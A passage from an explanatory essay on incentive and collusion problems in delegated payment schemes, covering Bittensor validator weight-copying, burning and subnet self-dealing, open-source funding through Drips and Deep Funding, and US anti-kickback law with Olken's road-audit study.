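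The performance figures are also hard to interpret. Lui and Sun measure a miner's performance by its "trust" score, which reflects how much validators agree about that miner. A miner that every validator rates as mediocre could have high trust and low pay even if nothing has gone wrong. An independent test of the miners' work would be better evidence. The data end the day before an upgrade that changed how the network values subnets, so the correlations may be different now.

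Lui and Sun propose giving more weight to performance and capping each wallet's counted stake at the 88th percentile. The cap would increase the number of wallets needed for a majority. But a large holder could avoid it by splitting its stake across several wallets, much as a finder in a referral chain can invent recruiters.

### Validators who copy

Scoring miners takes work, and other validators' scores are public. *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (Opentensor, 2024) reports that some validators skipped the work, copied recent scores and earned as much as honest validators or more. Copiers can earn more because the network rewards validators for agreeing with the benchmark. They can submit the latest benchmark itself, while honest validators' scores differ from it by chance. In Opentensor's simplified model of a single round, matching the benchmark is a validator's best strategy.

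Under the proposed remedy, called commit-reveal, each validator first submits a scrambled version of its scores that nobody can read and that it can't change afterwards. It reveals the real scores later, so a copier has only old scores to copy.

Suppose an honest validator earns 100 per round and spends 10 on evaluation, while a copier earns 100 and spends nothing. Suppose also that, under commit-reveal, the miners' correct scores change in half of the rounds, and the copier loses 30 in each of those rounds because its scores are outdated. The copier then earns 85 on average, compared with the honest validator's 90 after costs. If the correct scores changed in only one round in five, the copier would average 94, and copying would be more profitable than evaluating.

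The copier has another reason to continue when its returns are below average. Validators keep part of what their backers earn, 18 per cent by default in Opentensor's paper, and a copier that stopped validating and backed another validator would have to pay this fee. Opentensor therefore calculates that copying stays worthwhile until the copier's return falls below 82 per cent of the typical validator's.

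Commit-reveal also works best when the true quality of the work eventually becomes known, as with a weather forecast. Nobody can later look up the right score for a picture or a summary. For such work, Opentensor suggests comparing validators' reports with one another. It also mentions surprise tests with known answers, where a validator tested one time in ten would face a penalty about ten times as large, but leaves these for later work.

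Lui and Sun propose, among other changes, paying validators more for agreeing with the stake-weighted median, which they expect to discourage copying. Unless the scores stay hidden for long enough, this could make copying more profitable, because copying the median is the easiest way to agree with it.

Bittensor's release list includes a different approach, an optional "Null Consensus" that was still to come. It would base miners' pay on the scores given by the validator with the highest stake, and pay validators in proportion to their stake. Validators would earn nothing extra by copying others' scores or by scoring carefully. Miners would depend on one large holder to score carefully, and its main reason to do so would be to protect the value of its tokens.

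### Withholding pay from miners

Validators who together hold a majority of the stake can also punish a subnet they consider fraudulent by giving the entire score to a key that belongs to the subnet's owner. The network withholds the payment to that key, so neither the owner nor the miners receive it. Bittensor's *Subnet Code of Conduct (Draft)*, from March 2026, describes this practice, known as burning, as the way validators have enforced standards throughout the network's history.

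If the validators with most of the stake give real miners nothing, the benchmark for every real miner is zero, and any dissenting validator who keeps scoring them loses bonds and eventually income. The draft code presents this as an advantage, because not every validator has to care about enforcement. But the same power lets a dishonest majority give everything to miner B. The rules don't distinguish between the two uses, so the outcome depends on what the majority wants.

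The code relies on two incentives to keep validators honest. Validators hold large amounts of the network's tokens, which scams would devalue, and they depend on backers who can move their stake elsewhere. Both incentives are weaker than they look, because a validator bears only part of the damage from a scam but might receive all of a bribe to ignore it, and backers can easily see what return a validator pays but will find it much harder to judge whether it polices subnets fairly. Under the code, validators should also publish their evidence, give warnings and disclose conflicts of interest, but the code is labelled unofficial in its own text.

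Burning also reduces the subnet's income. According to Bittensor's *Miner Burn*, a subnet that withholds 30 per cent of its miners' pay keeps 70 per cent of its normal share of TAO, and one that withholds everything gets none. Taostats' *Runtime 445 (release v445)* records that an update restored this penalty on 12 August 2026. An owner therefore can't profit by directing miners' pay to its own known key. It could still register a miner under a wallet that nobody connects with it, so the false-identity problem remains.

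### Self-dealing by subnet owners

The draft code prohibits several ways for an owner to turn a subnet into private income: colluding with favoured miners, competing unfairly as a miner in the owner's own subnet, and making miners redirect their earnings to a "treasury" that the owner controls. The last closely resembles a kickback, since miners would be handing money back to the party that controls their access to work, though the arrangement may not be secret. The prohibitions don't show how common these practices are.

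More specific allegations appeared in May 2026. TAO Daily's *Bittensor Will Start Blocking Emissions on Bad-Actor Subnets Next Week* reported that Jacob Steeves, a co-founder of the network, planned to block payments to several kinds of subnet. Some had no code and used their stake to pass payments to their own keys. Others exploited the rule for dividing tokens between subnets, and Steeves named Subnet 104 as an example. TAO Daily's *Why Tao Templar Believes Bittensor’s Governance Evolution Matters* describes the accusation that Subnet 104's owner bought small amounts of the subnet's token to push up the price and attract payments.

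The same article explains why such cases are hard to judge. A legitimate subnet that gives the whole prize to its best miner can look like one that pays itself, and a subnet may withhold most of its miners' pay because it has real revenue to offset the tokens. Payment patterns alone therefore do not establish capture, just as repeated orders from one supplier did not in the earlier example.

The rule for dividing tokens between subnets has changed repeatedly. Until February 2025, the 64 largest validators set each subnet's share. An upgrade then tied the share to the price of the subnet's token. From November 2025 it depended on how much money investors put in or took out, and in June 2026 the network returned to using an average of past prices. Prices and flows both reflect what investors do with a token, not whether customers found the miners' work useful, so a subnet owner with enough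 money can try to influence them directly.

Bittensor's *The V440 Upgrade* (2026) describes a further change in July, meant to stop paying subnets that nobody uses. It multiplies each subnet's price-based share $s$ by

$$\frac{s^3}{s^3+\theta^3},$$

where $\theta$ is a threshold that falls near the 32nd-ranked subnet. A subnet at the threshold keeps half its weight, and one with half the threshold's share keeps a ninth. On figures from July, this cuts the portion going to the 94 subnets below the threshold from 38.4 to 12.5 per cent. The top eight go from 32.8 to 52.7 per cent.

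Owners now earn much less from holding an idle subnet, but those with subnets near the threshold gain more from raising their token's price. Bittensor calculates that a subnet ranked 36th would receive about 26 per cent more tokens if demand rose by 10 per cent. It presents this as a reward for growth, but an owner could collect the same reward by buying its own subnet's token. Averaging prices over time limits the effect of a brief burst of trading, so an owner would have to support the price for longer and risk more money.

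### Who can change the rules

Bittensor has no single employer that reviews the payments, so it matters who can alter the system. In April 2026, Covenant AI, which had run three subnets, left the network. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor co-founder Steeves of suspending payments to its subnets and selling tokens to pressure the company. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports that Steeves said he had no power to suspend payments. He said he had sold tokens because the subnets were not running and were withholding nearly all of their miners' pay.

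He also said that his sales affected payments in the same way as anyone else's and amounted to less than 1 per cent of what he had invested in Dare's teams. Even on his account, a large investor could reduce a subnet's income by selling, without any special permission, because payments at the time depended on the flow of money in and out.

About six weeks later, Steeves announced the plan to block payments to suspect subnets. TAO Daily described it as a temporary, top-down measure until the network had a governance system that could make such decisions. By August, Bittensor's documentation allowed for switching off a subnet's payments and giving its share to the others. Dare had also claimed that Steeves effectively controlled the three-person group that approves upgrades, which Steeves did not address in his reply. The later block shows that someone could override the formulas, though it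 doesn't prove that Steeves could have acted alone in April. Blocking payments may be the quickest way to stop an owner from paying itself, but it moves the risk of favouritism to whoever decides which subnets to block.

### Open-source funding

Drips, a funding service on the Ethereum blockchain, is closer to delegated payment in the strict sense. The maintainers of an open-source project choose what percentage of its income goes to the projects whose code it uses. Each of those projects can pass on part of what it receives in the same way.

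Suppose a donor gives $1,000 to an application whose maintainers pass on 30 per cent to a library, and the library's maintainers pass on 30 per cent to a smaller tool. The application keeps $700, the library $210 and the tool $90. If the application's maintainers pass on only 10 per cent, the library keeps $70 and the tool gets $30. Even if the library's maintainers then passed on everything, the tool would get only $100. The amount that reaches maintainers far down the chain depends on the share passed on at every step above them.

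A purely selfish maintainer would pass on nothing, because the library's code already exists and its licence usually allows free use. The agents that played a single round of Stag Hunt faced the same incentive. But a maintainer might share because the library needs upkeep, or because other developers expect it. Donors can also see the percentages the maintainer chose and support someone else, which gives them some of the power the students had over their leaders.

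Deep Funding, which began in the Ethereum community in 2024, takes the decision away from the maintainers. Entrants use computer models or prediction markets to propose how much credit each project deserves, and a human jury compares a sample of projects. The funders then favour the proposals that best match the jury's judgments. Since entrants don't know which comparisons the jury will make, they have a reason to get all of them right. The jury can thus influence how money is divided among thousands of projects after judging only a small number.

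The jury's own judgement limits how accurate this can be. Suppose two jurors agree in 89 per cent of comparisons between dissimilar projects, but in only 63 per cent of those between similar ones. Two people tossing coins would agree half the time. If each juror independently picks the better project with probability $p$, two of them agree with probability

$$p^2+(1-p)^2.$$

Agreement of 89 per cent then implies that a juror is right about 94 per cent of the time, and agreement of 63 per cent implies about 75 or 76 per cent. On those assumptions, a majority of three jurors would be right about 85 per cent of the time even for similar projects. If jurors share a bias, such as a preference for famous projects, they could agree more often and still be wrong, and adding jurors wouldn't correct the bias.

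An outside assessor removes the maintainer's motive to keep too much, since the maintainer no longer sets the split. It also creates reasons to cheat that don't exist under Drips. A maintainer who invents a dependency under Drips only pays itself with its own money, but when an outsider assigns the credit, an invented dependency might attract money that would otherwise go to someone else. A maintainer might also split one library into two in the hope that jurors will value the parts more than the whole, much as a data supplier gains by splitting a dataset.

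Entrants in Deep Funding, like Bittensor's validators, earn more by predicting other people's judgement than by being right when those people are wrong. But Deep Funding's jurors form their opinions separately from the entrants, whereas Bittensor's benchmark is made up of the validators' own scores. A wealthy Deep Funding entrant therefore can't change the jurors' opinions by staking more money, although it could try to bribe a juror.

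### Kickbacks in US government subcontracting

Government contracting has a longer record of dishonest middle agents and an explicit law against them. The Anti-Kickback Act of 1986, now the kickback chapter of the U.S. Code, bans payments made to obtain improper favourable treatment at any level of the subcontracting chain. The ban applies even if the government paid no more as a result, so a subcontractor that wins work with a bribe breaks the law even when it charges the normal rate.

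Someone who knowingly and wilfully breaks the anti-kickback law faces up to ten years in prison. In a civil case, the government can recover twice the amount of each kickback, plus a penalty for each occurrence, originally capped at $10,000. A company can also owe the amount of the kickback if its employee or subcontractor was responsible, even if the company didn't know.

The civil penalty would be a weak deterrent without the threat of prison. For example, an employee who takes a $100,000 kickback and would owe $210,000 if caught still gains on average if the chance of being caught is below about 48 per cent. The chance is probably much lower, because both sides want to hide the payment.

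Contractors with reasonable grounds to suspect a kickback must also promptly report it in writing to the agency's inspector general or the Justice Department. Larger contracts require procedures to prevent and detect kickbacks. The reporting duty works partly against a company's interests, because reporting its own employee may reveal a debt that it would otherwise never have to pay.

Another law, the False Claims Act, lets a whistleblower receive between 15 and 30 per cent of what the government recovers from a contractor that submitted false bills. If the guilty parties stand to lose $1 million, they would pay up to that much for silence, while the whistleblower would earn between $150,000 and $300,000 for talking. Under Tirole's condition, money alone makes honesty the better choice only if a bribe is worth at least 70 to 85 per cent less to the witness than it costs the guilty parties.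 That is possible, because a witness who accepts hush money risks prosecution and has to trust criminals to keep their word.

In 2011 the Justice Department announced that Tamimi Global, which ran dining halls for American troops in Kuwait and Iraq, would pay $13 million to resolve criminal and civil allegations, including that it paid kickbacks to an employee of KBR, the prime contractor that gave Tamimi its subcontracts. The Army reimbursed KBR's costs and paid it a fee on top. Under such a contract, the government pays for all the padding in a subcontractor's bill, compared with 60 per cent in the earlier refund example. Because the kickbacks went to an employee, the person choosing the subcontractor was spending mostly the government's money and none of his own.

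Settlements like this one cover only discovered deals. An auditor has little to notice when a subcontractor pays for favourable treatment but charges an ordinary price. Prosecutors also have no reason to work out what the same meals would have cost if another company had supplied them or the Army had bought them directly.

A field experiment in Indonesia avoided both problems by measuring losses directly and varying the chance of an audit. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied more than 600 villages about to build roads with public money. He told randomly chosen villages that government auditors were certain to inspect their project, instead of the usual chance of about 4 per cent. Engineers later dug samples from the finished roads and compared the cost of the materials and labour with what each village claimed to have spent.

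The promise of an audit reduced missing spending by about 8 percentage points, but most of the losses continued. It also led the people running the projects to hire more of their relatives. An auditor can check whether a village paid for gravel it never received, but can less easily object to the hiring of a relative who did the work.
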